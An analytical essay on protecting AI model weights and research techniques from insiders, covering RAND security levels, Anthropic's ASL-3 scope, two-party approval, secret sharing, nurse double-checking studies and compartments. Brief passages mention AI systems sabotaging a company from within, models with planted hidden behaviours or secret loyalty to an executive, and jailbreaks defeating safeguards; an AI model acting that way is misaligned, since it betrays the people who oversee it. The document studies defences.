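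### RAND's security levels

Outsiders could compare companies' security more easily if every company used the same standard, such as the five security levels for model weights that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 RAND report. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 2 professionals who look for easy targets, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, level 4 ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations.

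A scale of this kind gives a security team a target, but the team still has to work out what to build. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposed 262 controls for the third level, adapted from the NIST catalogue. They address 31 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to be introduced in stages and estimates that this would take a company six to twelve months.

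The NIST catalogue includes controls for least privilege, separation of duties and dual authorization, which a company can use to divide access to its model weights. The total number of controls in place would be a poor guide to whether it had done so, because a company could adopt 250 of the 262 and leave out the few that stop one person from copying a model. It would be more useful to know whether copying the weights requires a second approver, whether granting someone permission to copy them does too, and how many people have that permission. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 did not agree on how many people should have it.

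*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed standard for the highest level of security, meant to defend against institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The first version, published in May, argues that AI data centres need their own standards that take account of the effect on productivity and can be kept up to date.

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Both address organised crime, but SL3 is also aimed at insider threats, while ASL-3 leaves out the insiders best placed to steal a model. A company that met ASL-3 would therefore not necessarily meet SL3.

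### Which insiders the protections cover

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, not skill. Basic insiders have no persistent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insiders have persistent access or can request temporary access. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must cover. The policy had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard first took effect in the same month as the revision, so Anthropic never had to meet the broader version for a released model.

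| Who might try to steal the weights | Within ASL-3's scope? |
|---|---|
| Criminal group or another company's espionage team | Yes |
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Employee who can request temporary access | No |
| Engineer or executive with persistent access | No |
| State programme that targets Anthropic specifically | No |
| Cloud provider's employee with access to the machines | Disputed |

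The standard therefore excludes everyone who is entitled to request weights through the two-party system. The system still applies to them and may well stop one of them acting alone, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole would. In the five-administrator example, Ana would be out of scope because she can copy the weights. Eli has no access to them, which makes him look like a basic insider, but he can give himself Ana's permission at any time. A definition based on effective access would put him in the same category as Ana.

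Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The weapons danger behind ASL-3 is that many people could gain access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that too few employees could steal a model to significantly affect the risk. The standard's other concern at the time was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not require anyone to steal weights.

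This argument is reasonable if the main worry is how many people might steal a model, but a single thief could publish the file for many others to use, and nobody could recall it. The argument also leaves a gap in the protection against rival companies, which covers an espionage team that breaks in from outside but not an engineer with access to the weights whom the same team has bribed. The case of Linwei Ding, who took trade secrets from Google while working with two other companies, suggests that rivals do not always need to break in.

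Anthropic later gave a different reason for the exclusion. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". ai.rud.is reports that by August Anthropic was adding that no leading AI developer met that standard. The two reasons are compatible, since a company may think a protection unnecessary for today's models and also be unable to provide it. But the second is more worrying, because it would remain true if the models became dangerous enough to need the protection.

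The position of cloud providers is less clear. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their platforms, and some of their employees presumably have access to machines that hold the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 2.2, which was in force when ASL-3 began, did not explicitly list these employees. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, argues that nobody would naturally call an Amazon or Google employee an Anthropic insider. If so, the exclusion for sophisticated insiders does not cover them, and Anthropic has promised to protect the weights against them.

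The post also discusses whether a giant cloud company might fall under another of Anthropic's exclusions, which covers about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop novel attacks. A company like that could perhaps qualify, but the exclusion seems to have been written with very difficult break-ins in mind, and someone who already runs the machines may not need to break in.

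Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that a technician who can touch a server does not necessarily have authorised access to the weights on it, so the protections can still hold with that technician in scope. In 2025 Anthropic required outside hosts to have security controls equivalent to its own, including access approval for model deployments, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. These requirements should help against a technician who acts alone, but they offer less assurance against the host's senior administrators and executives, who control the people and systems that enforce them. The administrators may be able to grant themselves access, much as Eli can, and Anthropic's own two-party rule would not necessarily stop them.

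The disagreement is partly about the word "insider" and partly about facts that outsiders cannot check. Even if everyone accepted the narrow definition, they would still need to know whether someone at a cloud provider could read the weights without Anthropic's agreement. A contract forbidding this would let Anthropic sue the provider, but it would protect the weights less well than a system in which the provider cannot read them alone.

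### Plans for stricter controls

The July 2026 version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much stricter about insiders. Once AI systems can fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic thinks that even malicious employees with the most access should not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Companies would probably need internal divisions, controls or monitoring that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". They would also need security roughly at RAND's fourth level.

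Anthropic does not commit to these recommendations unless others follow them. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone to build safeguards, the least careful companies might set the pace. This argument makes sense for security work that would take years or slow all research. It is less convincing for rules that bind the chief executive, since requiring a second person's approval for a few dangerous actions would probably take little time. Anthropic's two-party control already covers "any employee" who needs the weights, which presumably includes its executives. The recommendation also covers how senior people use less restricted internal models and whether they could modify a model without permission.

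Anthropic plans to monitor insiders more closely. The October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development work. AI systems would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. This could catch a theft or a tampered training run that no single manager would notice. However, the monitoring would not require anyone to get approval before acting, and people who could alter the records or adjust the search could still hide what they did.

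The company also aims to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027 by completing a strong majority of the security improvements on its list. It thinks AI able to automate the work of top research teams is plausible as soon as early 2027, so the hardening may come too late for the models that most need it.

Anthropic has also explored moving its most sensitive work onto networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026 it doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Such a network would make remote theft much harder, but a second person would still need to check the staff who could enter it or move files in or out.

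Another prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could expose someone who had secretly swapped in an altered version. While building it, Anthropic began attaching cryptographic signatures to all the text that its models exchange internally, and these have already revealed one harmless but extremely rare fault. The prototype cannot detect a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training if the company approved the finished model, because the answers will match the approved weights.

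## How many people must agree, and whether they really check

Anthropic requires two people to agree before anyone gets access to its model weights. Another company might require three, or let any two of a hundred engineers decide. In such rules, *n* is the number of people who may take part and *k* is the number who must agree. If any *k* of the *n* can act and no smaller group can, cryptographers call the arrangement a (*k*, *n*) threshold scheme. A higher *k* makes it harder for dishonest people to act, but also for honest people when some of their colleagues are away.

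### Splitting a key among several holders

The simplest way to enforce a threshold is with software that counts approvals, but whoever controls that software can bypass the threshold. A company can also encrypt the weights and divide the key so that at least *k* people must combine their shares to decrypt them.

Ordinary locks can do this too, but it takes an absurd number of locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. Every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, and each of the other six scientists must carry a key to that lock. No two groups can share a lock, because together they have at least six members and should be able to open everything. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries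 252 keys.

Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general *k* points fix exactly one curve of the form

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

The secret is a₀, the height of the curve at x = 0, and software chooses the other coefficients at random. The first holder receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on. Any *k* holders can work out the curve and read off the secret.

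Suppose the five administrators from the earlier example share the secret 7, and any two of them should be able to recover it. With *k* = 2 the curve is a straight line, and the software randomly picks a slope of 4. Shamir's method divides each value on the line by a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders, in this case 13, and keeps only the remainder.

| Holder | x | 7 + 4x | Share (remainder after dividing by 13) |
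|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Ben | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 23 | 10 |
| Eli | 5 | 27 | 1 |

If Ben and Dev combine their shares, the line goes from 2 to 10 as x goes from 2 to 4, so its slope is 4. Going back two steps from Ben's point to x = 0 gives 2 − 8 = −6, which is the same as 7 when only remainders after dividing by 13 count.

Ben cannot learn anything about the secret from his share alone. A slope of 1 would fit his share if the secret were 0, and a slope of 12 would fit if it were 4. Each of the thirteen possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and since the software chose the slope at random, all thirteen remain equally likely. A real key is a far longer number, but the same reasoning holds however much computing power an attacker has.

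The holders can get new shares without changing the secret, because the software only has to draw a new random curve through the same starting point. A thief who stole one share before the change and another after it cannot combine them. This helps when someone leaves the company, since nobody can be sure a former employee has destroyed their share.

The key is protected only while it is divided. Whoever creates the shares could see the whole key, and so could whoever controls the machine that reassembles it. Shamir describes a device for signing company cheques that reads the magnetic cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signing key and later destroys the copy. But a model uses decrypted weights whenever it answers questions, so dividing the key does little against someone who administers the model's servers. Dividing a key is better suited to protecting things people rarely need,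 such as a backup copy of the weights or the key that signs a new release.

### Choosing the number

To see what a company gains and loses by raising *k*, suppose that it has five holders. Each has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the company needs them, and one holder's state has no bearing on another's. The chance that exactly *j* of the five are corrupt is

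C(5, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99⁵⁻ʲ,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from five. Adding this up from *j* = *k* to *j* = 5 gives the chance that there are enough corrupt holders to act alone. The same method gives the chance that fewer than *k* are reachable. The last column of the table adds a 0.1% chance that one shared weakness compromises all five holders at once.

| k | Enough corrupt holders to act alone | Too few reachable to act | Enough corrupt or compromised, with a shared weakness |
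|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 0.046% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.86% | 0.10% |
| 4 | under 0.00001% | 8.1% | 0.10% |
| 5 | under 0.00001% | 41% | 0.10% |

Requiring two people instead of one cuts the risk from corrupt holders fiftyfold and adds very little delay. Requiring a third cuts that risk about a further hundredfold, but locks the company out nearly once in every hundred attempts. If all five must agree, they will fail to assemble about two times in five. Each also has a veto, which Shamir warned "can paralyze the activities of the group". When *k* of *n* holders must agree, any *n* − *k* + 1 can block an action by refusing, so with three of five, it takes three people to act and three to block.

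Whether two or three people should have to agree depends on the action. In this example, going from two to three lowers the chance of misuse by about 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of a lock-out by about 0.8. The third person is worth adding if misuse would do more than about eight times as much harm as a lock-out. Theft of the weights is easily that much worse, since nobody can recall a stolen file, while a lock-out may only delay some work until the next day. For an emergency shutdown, two is probably better.

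The size of the pool of eligible approvers also matters. If *k* stays at two and the pool grows from five to ten, the chance that at least two are corrupt rises from 0.098% to 0.43%. With a hundred eligible approvers, it is 26%. The real danger is smaller because two corrupt people would still have to find each other, but it still grows with the pool.

All of this assumes that the holders fail independently. The last column adds a 0.1% chance of a shared weakness, such as a flaw in the laptops that all five use or a help desk that can reset all their passwords. That doubles the risk at *k* = 2 and multiplies it by about a hundred at *k* = 3, and no choice of *k* brings the risk below 0.1%. Once a company requires two or three people to agree, it will usually gain more by giving them different equipment and having them answer to different people than by requiring a fourth.

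### When nobody can get in

A shared cause can also make all five holders unreachable at once. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the chance of a lock-out at *k* = 1 rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%, and again no choice of *k* removes this risk.

Facebook had a failure of this kind on October 4, 2021. Facebook (2021) traced it the next day to routine maintenance on the company's backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. An engineer's command, meant to measure spare capacity, disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but the tool had a bug. The company had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, so outsiders still do not know what the command or the bug was.

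The loss of the backbone then triggered a second failure. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that the rest of the internet uses to find the company. Those servers withdraw their addresses if they lose contact with the data centres, because that normally means a local connection is faulty. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their addresses and nobody could reach them, even though they were still working.

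Engineers could not get into the data centres remotely, and the emergency backup network was down as well. Many of their internal tools for investigating the problem depended on the servers that had just become unreachable. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which it had designed to be hard to enter. The routers inside were hard to modify even for someone standing next to them. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk by one of the company's reliability engineers.

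Facebook's engineers were available, but their ways in all depended on the network they needed to repair. Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone refused an approval. Facebook acknowledged that its protections against intruders had slowed the recovery, but still judged them worth having because they improve security every day and such outages should be rare. That seems reasonable for a social network, which loses money during an outage and then recovers. The trade-off would be much worse for a company that could not stop a misbehaving AI model for six hours. Such a company needs a way to stop the model that still works when the main network and the approval software fail, like the locked room that Google keeps for repairing its access system.

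Facebook's engineers had long run "storm" drills, in which they take a data centre or a whole region offline, and this experience helped them restore services without overloading the power supply. But they had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. An AI company with a divided key could run a similar drill by asking the key's holders to assemble and recover it with the office network switched off.

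### Do more people make a system safer?

The calculation assumes that each person's reliability doesn't depend on how many others there are. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged that assumption after the September 11 attacks, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

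Sagan described three ways that adding guards can reduce security. First, one part's failure can bring down the whole system. An extra engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all power but more likely to be destroyed by an engine fire, and each new guard might similarly be the one who lets attackers in. Second, guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to notice trouble. Third, managers who feel well protected may become overconfident and take on more dangerous work, which offsets the added safety.

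The point about infiltrators applies only partly to approvals. One disloyal guard may be enough to open a gate, which is the case where *k* = 1. Under two-party control, a disloyal approver still needs an accomplice. The point is therefore a reason against enlarging the pool of approvers, but not against requiring more of them to agree.

Shirking is more of a problem, because it weakens the check itself. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 75% of bad requests. Two reviewers who are equally careful and make unrelated mistakes would catch 1 − 0.25², or about 94%. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, the pair catches 75%, and the company has paid for a second reviewer without catching any more bad requests. If they relax further, the pair catches fewer than the single reviewer did.

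The outcome therefore depends on how much people relax, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that nobody had public data on this. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for every colleague added. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time, five succeed 56% of the time, and six never succeed. Bunn instead assumed that each new colleague reduces a guard's remaining effectiveness by 15%. Five guards then succeed about 92% of the time, and larger forces get worse only slowly. If the reduction is 5%, five guards succeed about 99% of the time. Bunn thought his version more plausible because many sites with long experience employ large guard forces, but he did not claim to know how effectiveness actually declines.

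Bunn also pointed out that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor would be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers, but would matter much less among twenty. But he also described some dangers of adding guards that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that expands quickly may overwork its existing guards, rush background checks or hold down pay, and interviews with guards suggested that all three happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001. An AI company that suddenly needs many more approvers could make the same mistakes.

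Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulated site starts with eight guards, needs ten, and keeps hiring until it seems secure. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not make the site less secure. With infiltration, security rose at first but fell before reaching its target, and shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence was harmless by itself but kept the site close to the point where infiltration could make security fall.

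The fall depends heavily on one assumption, that the chance of infiltration rises tenfold as the number of guards goes from 10% to 20% above what managers can supervise. Ghaffarzadegan had no field data to set that figure, so the simulation is better evidence that Sagan's argument is coherent than that it describes real sites. The practical advice to expand supervision along with the guard force is sensible whether or not it does.

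Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy in the engineering sense, because a spare part can do the whole job of the part it replaces, while one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. The same doubt applies to an approver who does not understand a change and so cannot catch what a colleague has missed.

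Sagan and Bunn agreed that insider threats are important. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which they wrote together, reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

### What happens when nurses check each other

Hospitals provide some of the data missing from the argument about guards. Many require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it, and researchers can watch whether the second nurse really checks it.

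Between April and September 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. A double check was compulsory for 3,563 of the doses, and hospital policy required the two nurses to check independently, without telling each other what they expected to find.

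| How nurses handled the compulsory double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check by a second nurse | 36 | 1.0% |
| "Primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information first | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A second nurse almost always came and checked, as the rule required, but the nurses almost never checked in a way that served the rule's purpose. Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and other doses had 71. These counts are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the result is consistent with no effect.

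Double checks that nurses chose to make looked more useful. Of 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require a double check, nurses asked for one in 416 cases. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. A nurse who asks for help because something seems doubtful may get a more attentive check than one who asks because the rules require it. But the comparison was not randomized, and the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in other ways.

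Koyama and colleagues reached a similarly cautious view in a review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020). Only three were of good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. Across the 13 studies, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of the doses that required it. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

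Researchers can test double-checking more directly in simulated emergencies, where they can plant errors. In one randomised trial with 43 pairs of nurses, 7 of the 21 pairs told to double-check noticed the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs told to check singly. The second check seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake.

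Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks when they were interrupted, short of time, unable to find a colleague or confident that the risk was low. They also cite earlier research suggesting that two checkers may each leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question senior ones. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some hospitals, though few researchers had evaluated them well.

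Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals concentrate double checks on higher-risk situations. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, provides only weak evidence against this. Compared with units that double-checked everything, units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors. If less checking explained that result, units with no second check should also have reported frequent errors more often, but they did not differ clearly from units that checked everything. The units also counted their own errors, and a unit that looks harder may report more.

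### From drug doses to software approvals

Software can refuse to release a change or open a file until a second person has approved, which prevents people from skipping the check when they are busy, as happened in the hospitals. It cannot ensure that the approver thinks about the request. An engineer will usually read the requester's explanation before approving, which is what the Sydney researchers called priming. A company could instead show the approver only the change and ask for a short description of what it does before revealing the explanation. The hospital studies give a reason to try this but little evidence that it works, because so few nurses checked independently.

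Reviewing a request is most like checking a drug dose when the request is narrow. Permission to copy a named file for two hours has only a few details, which someone can verify in minutes. A change of several hundred lines to training code is much harder to judge, so reviewers probably miss more. But engineers, unlike a nurse giving an injection, can test code before release and undo many changes afterwards.

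The hospital studies also concern honest mistakes, while companies adopt two-party control largely to stop dishonest people. An inattentive approver will let a thief's request through as readily as anyone else's. But the thief doesn't know in advance that the approver will be inattentive, and has to put a false reason on record under their own name. This may deter some thefts even when approvers check badly. The studies of nurses could not measure this effect.

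Checking also takes time. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital, at an estimated cost of 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. A software company that required careful approval of every small change would use a similar amount of staff time, and its approvers would learn to approve changes without checking them. It makes more sense to require approval only for a few dangerous actions and give people time to check them properly.

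A company can also test how well its own approvers check requests by sending them a fake request for the weights, with a flawed reason, on an ordinary working day. Bunn proposed a similar test for guards, using exercises designed by an independent team in which mock attackers try to break in. The argument about shirking depends on the share of fake requests that approvers refuse. A company that reported this share would tell outsiders more than one that reported only how many approvals it requires.

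### Two approvers with the same boss

Even careful approvers may not be independent if one person can promote or dismiss them both. Suppose any given employee has a 30% chance of giving in to an improper order from the chief executive. If the order needs approval from two particular people who decide separately, the chance that both give in is 9%. If the chief executive can replace anyone who refuses and try up to five people in total, the chance of finding two who agree is 47%. Much like Eli's power to grant permissions, the power to appoint approvers lets one person assemble the required number of approvals.

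In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, the deputy attorney general also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, as a case of officials refusing instructions they thought unethical. The refusals did not stop the dismissal, but they made it public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within weeks. A refusal inside a company does much less good if nobody outside hears of it.

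Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems capable enough to help a small group seize control of a country. The head of an AI company might demand sole access to the strongest model, citing security or productivity. They might also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them. At present this would need help from skilled staff, any of whom might refuse or tell others. That safeguard might disappear if AI systems did the staff's work.

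The scenario, written in April 2025, assumes AI well beyond what existed then and includes no estimate of how many executives would attempt such a thing. But it exposes a conflict in ordinary security advice. To prevent theft, a company that keeps cutting the number of people with access may end up with a handful who all answer to the chief executive.

Their remedies mostly involve people whom the executive does not control. They want security measures that work even against senior executives, and audits for secret loyalties that cover a model's training data and code as well as its behaviour. They also want companies to share information about their models and computing power, and to give several independent parties access to the most capable systems, though not necessarily to the weights.

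A threshold scheme can build in some of this independence or remove it, depending on how its shares are allocated. Shamir noted that a company could give its president three shares of a cheque-signing key, each vice-president two and every other executive one. If three shares are enough to sign (*k* = 3), the president can sign alone. That may be convenient for cheques, but it would defeat the purpose of dividing control over model weights.

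The opposite arrangement requires consent from two separate groups. The company splits the key into two random parts that add up to the whole, and shares one part among employees and the other among outsiders. Suppose three employees and two outsiders hold shares, and an action needs one person from each group. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that too few people are reachable is about 1.1%, compared with 0.046% when any two of the five can act. In return, a chief executive who controls all three employees still needs an outsider, whereas under the any-two rule the employees would be enough. The chance that at least one outsider is corrupt is about 2%.

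The outsiders add little if the chief executive chooses them or can change the software so that it no longer requires them. Someone else has to choose them, and they should also have to agree to any change to the rule. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose. They expect government oversight and technically enforced terms of service to be harder to remove, because a leader cannot abolish these alone. They also think that some leaders would never consider seizing power without an obvious opportunity.

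An outside approver also needs enough information to know when to refuse. An approver who sees only a short request and a reason written by the company's staff is in the same position as the second nurse who hears the dose before checking it. To judge whether something is hidden in a training run, the approver would need to read the data and the code, which are among the things a company most wants to keep secret.

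## Keeping knowledge in separate compartments on purpose

Companies keep their training data and code from outsiders, and may also want to keep parts of both from their own staff. The usual rule is need-to-know, under which people may read only what their jobs require. A compartment applies this rule to one body of information, such as a team's training method, by listing the people who may see it. Senior staff who aren't on the list can't see it either.

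Two-person approval and separation of duties limit what people can do with a system, while compartments limit what they know about it. Engineers remember what they have learned after they lose access, so a compartment has to stop them from learning a secret in the first place. Compartments also make it harder for colleagues to catch each other's mistakes, a problem the other rules mostly avoid. Dev, one of the five administrators, can warn Chloe that an edit she is about to approve looks wrong even if he can't edit the live prompt himself, but he has to be able to read it.

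### Why a technique is harder to lock up than a model

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how a company might protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways of training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently.

A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, and the size of the file slows a thief down. But a technique may exist as code, in a design document, on a slide, in a chat thread and in the heads of the people who invented it. Describing one can take anything from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to defend. For example, they note that a researcher could give away the attention mechanism of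 the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief one model, but stealing a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, given enough computing power, data and engineers. The advantage may last for years, or only for weeks if rivals are about to discover the same method.

The RAND team lists 44 attack vectors for techniques, of which 38 come from its earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

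- planting training data that later makes a model leak secrets
- getting information from former employees
- drawing secrets out of someone in friendly conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder.

Someone listening at a dinner might well learn a technique, though they couldn't get a file of weights that way. The experts RAND consulted were most concerned about spying through people. They also thought some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, were open even to an amateur with a few days and $1,000.

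### One question at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection for techniques, based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. Informal compartments begin at level 2. By level 4, no single insider should be able to access a complete set of the company's techniques.

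The report follows one invented request through every level. A training team has found a recipe that produces a model of a given ability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the data team, has to decide which data to prioritise next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, but not the recipe itself.

| Level | How Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets through her account or her team's systems | What Chen loses |
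|---|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe | Nothing |
| 1 | She reads the recipe in the training team's files | The recipe and other teams' techniques | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work | Some time, and the means to check the summary |
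| 3 | The head of the training compartment authorises a cleaned summary, which travels through a logged channel | The cleaned summary and her own team's work | The freedom to question many teams without raising an alarm |
| 4 | Two members of the compartment approve the summary, and software marks her copy | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy to her | The freedom to share her own documents that draw on the summary |
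| 5 | Administrators pass on her request, and two people carry the answer between separate buildings | The same, with no network link to any other team | Any conversation with the people who know the recipe |

RAND describes the attacker's side in detail. Most of Chen's losses are inferences from the procedures she has to follow.

The largest gain comes early, when a team leader starts sending a summary instead of the recipe, because an attacker who takes over Chen's account can then no longer get the recipe from it. The higher levels add little protection against this attack. They mainly make it harder to get the recipe in other ways, such as breaking into the training team's servers or recruiting someone with access to several compartments. At level 5, an attacker has to attack each compartment separately.

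The summary has a weakness at every level, because it covers only what Chen asked about. Suppose the recipe works badly with a kind of data her team plans to add next month. Chen doesn't know enough about the recipe to ask about this, and the author of the summary doesn't know her plans. The summary could be accurate and still lead her to the wrong decision. Without compartments, she might have spotted the problem by reading the recipe.

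At level 3, software also flags people who request material from many compartments, since a spy might do that. But an engineer who suspects a fault involving several teams would do the same. If being flagged leads to an unpleasant interview, engineers will probably learn to ask fewer questions.

Another level 4 measure is to give people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that a leaked copy reveals its source. The company then has to make sure the differences don't mislead anyone who uses the recipe, and somebody has to know which version is correct.

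### Is the security worth the lost work?

The 20 experts agreed that protecting techniques requires compartments and that insiders are among the main dangers. They largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these measures were essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

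The sharpest dispute was over lost productivity. Both sides generally agreed that strong security was needed and would reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the loss. Only one of the 20 panelists had expertise in AI research, so the panel included few people who would have to work under the rules. RAND later sought comments through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but did not measure how much any level of security would slow research.

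Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that level 5 is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several domains. They advise companies to arrange the work so that few people need access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Compartments can quickly get in the way of combining ideas. If a company divides 20 techniques equally among compartments and lets each person see only one, no single person can combine techniques from different compartments.

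| Compartments | Share of techniques one person can leak | Pairs of techniques that someone can see together | Groups of three that someone can see together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 21% |
| 4 | 25% | 21% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 0% |

With four compartments, one person can leak only a quarter of the techniques, but for about four-fifths of the possible pairs, nobody knows both techniques. A sensible company would do better by grouping related techniques together, though it would still miss combinations that nobody expected to be useful.

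Whether compartments are worth the delay they cause depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose they slow a company's research by 20%, so that it loses about 2.4 months of progress a year. If a serious leak would wipe out a 12-month lead over its rivals, the compartments have to cut the yearly chance of such a leak by at least 20 percentage points to make up for the delay (12 × 0.20 = 2.4). If they slow research by only 5%, a cut of five points is enough. This calculation counts only the race with rivals. A much smaller reduction might justify the delay for a technique that could help someone build a weapon.

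### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The American project to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War relied heavily on keeping knowledge in separate compartments. Workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, controlled all travel between sites. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb, while a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium for it. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and those below them did not know what their work was for.

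In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls how keeping knowledge in separate compartments nearly led to a disaster. The Oak Ridge plant kept failing to measure how much of the explosive form of uranium its samples contained, despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see what was wrong. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè eventually went. At the plant he saw workers wheeling along a tank of uranium dissolved in water and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

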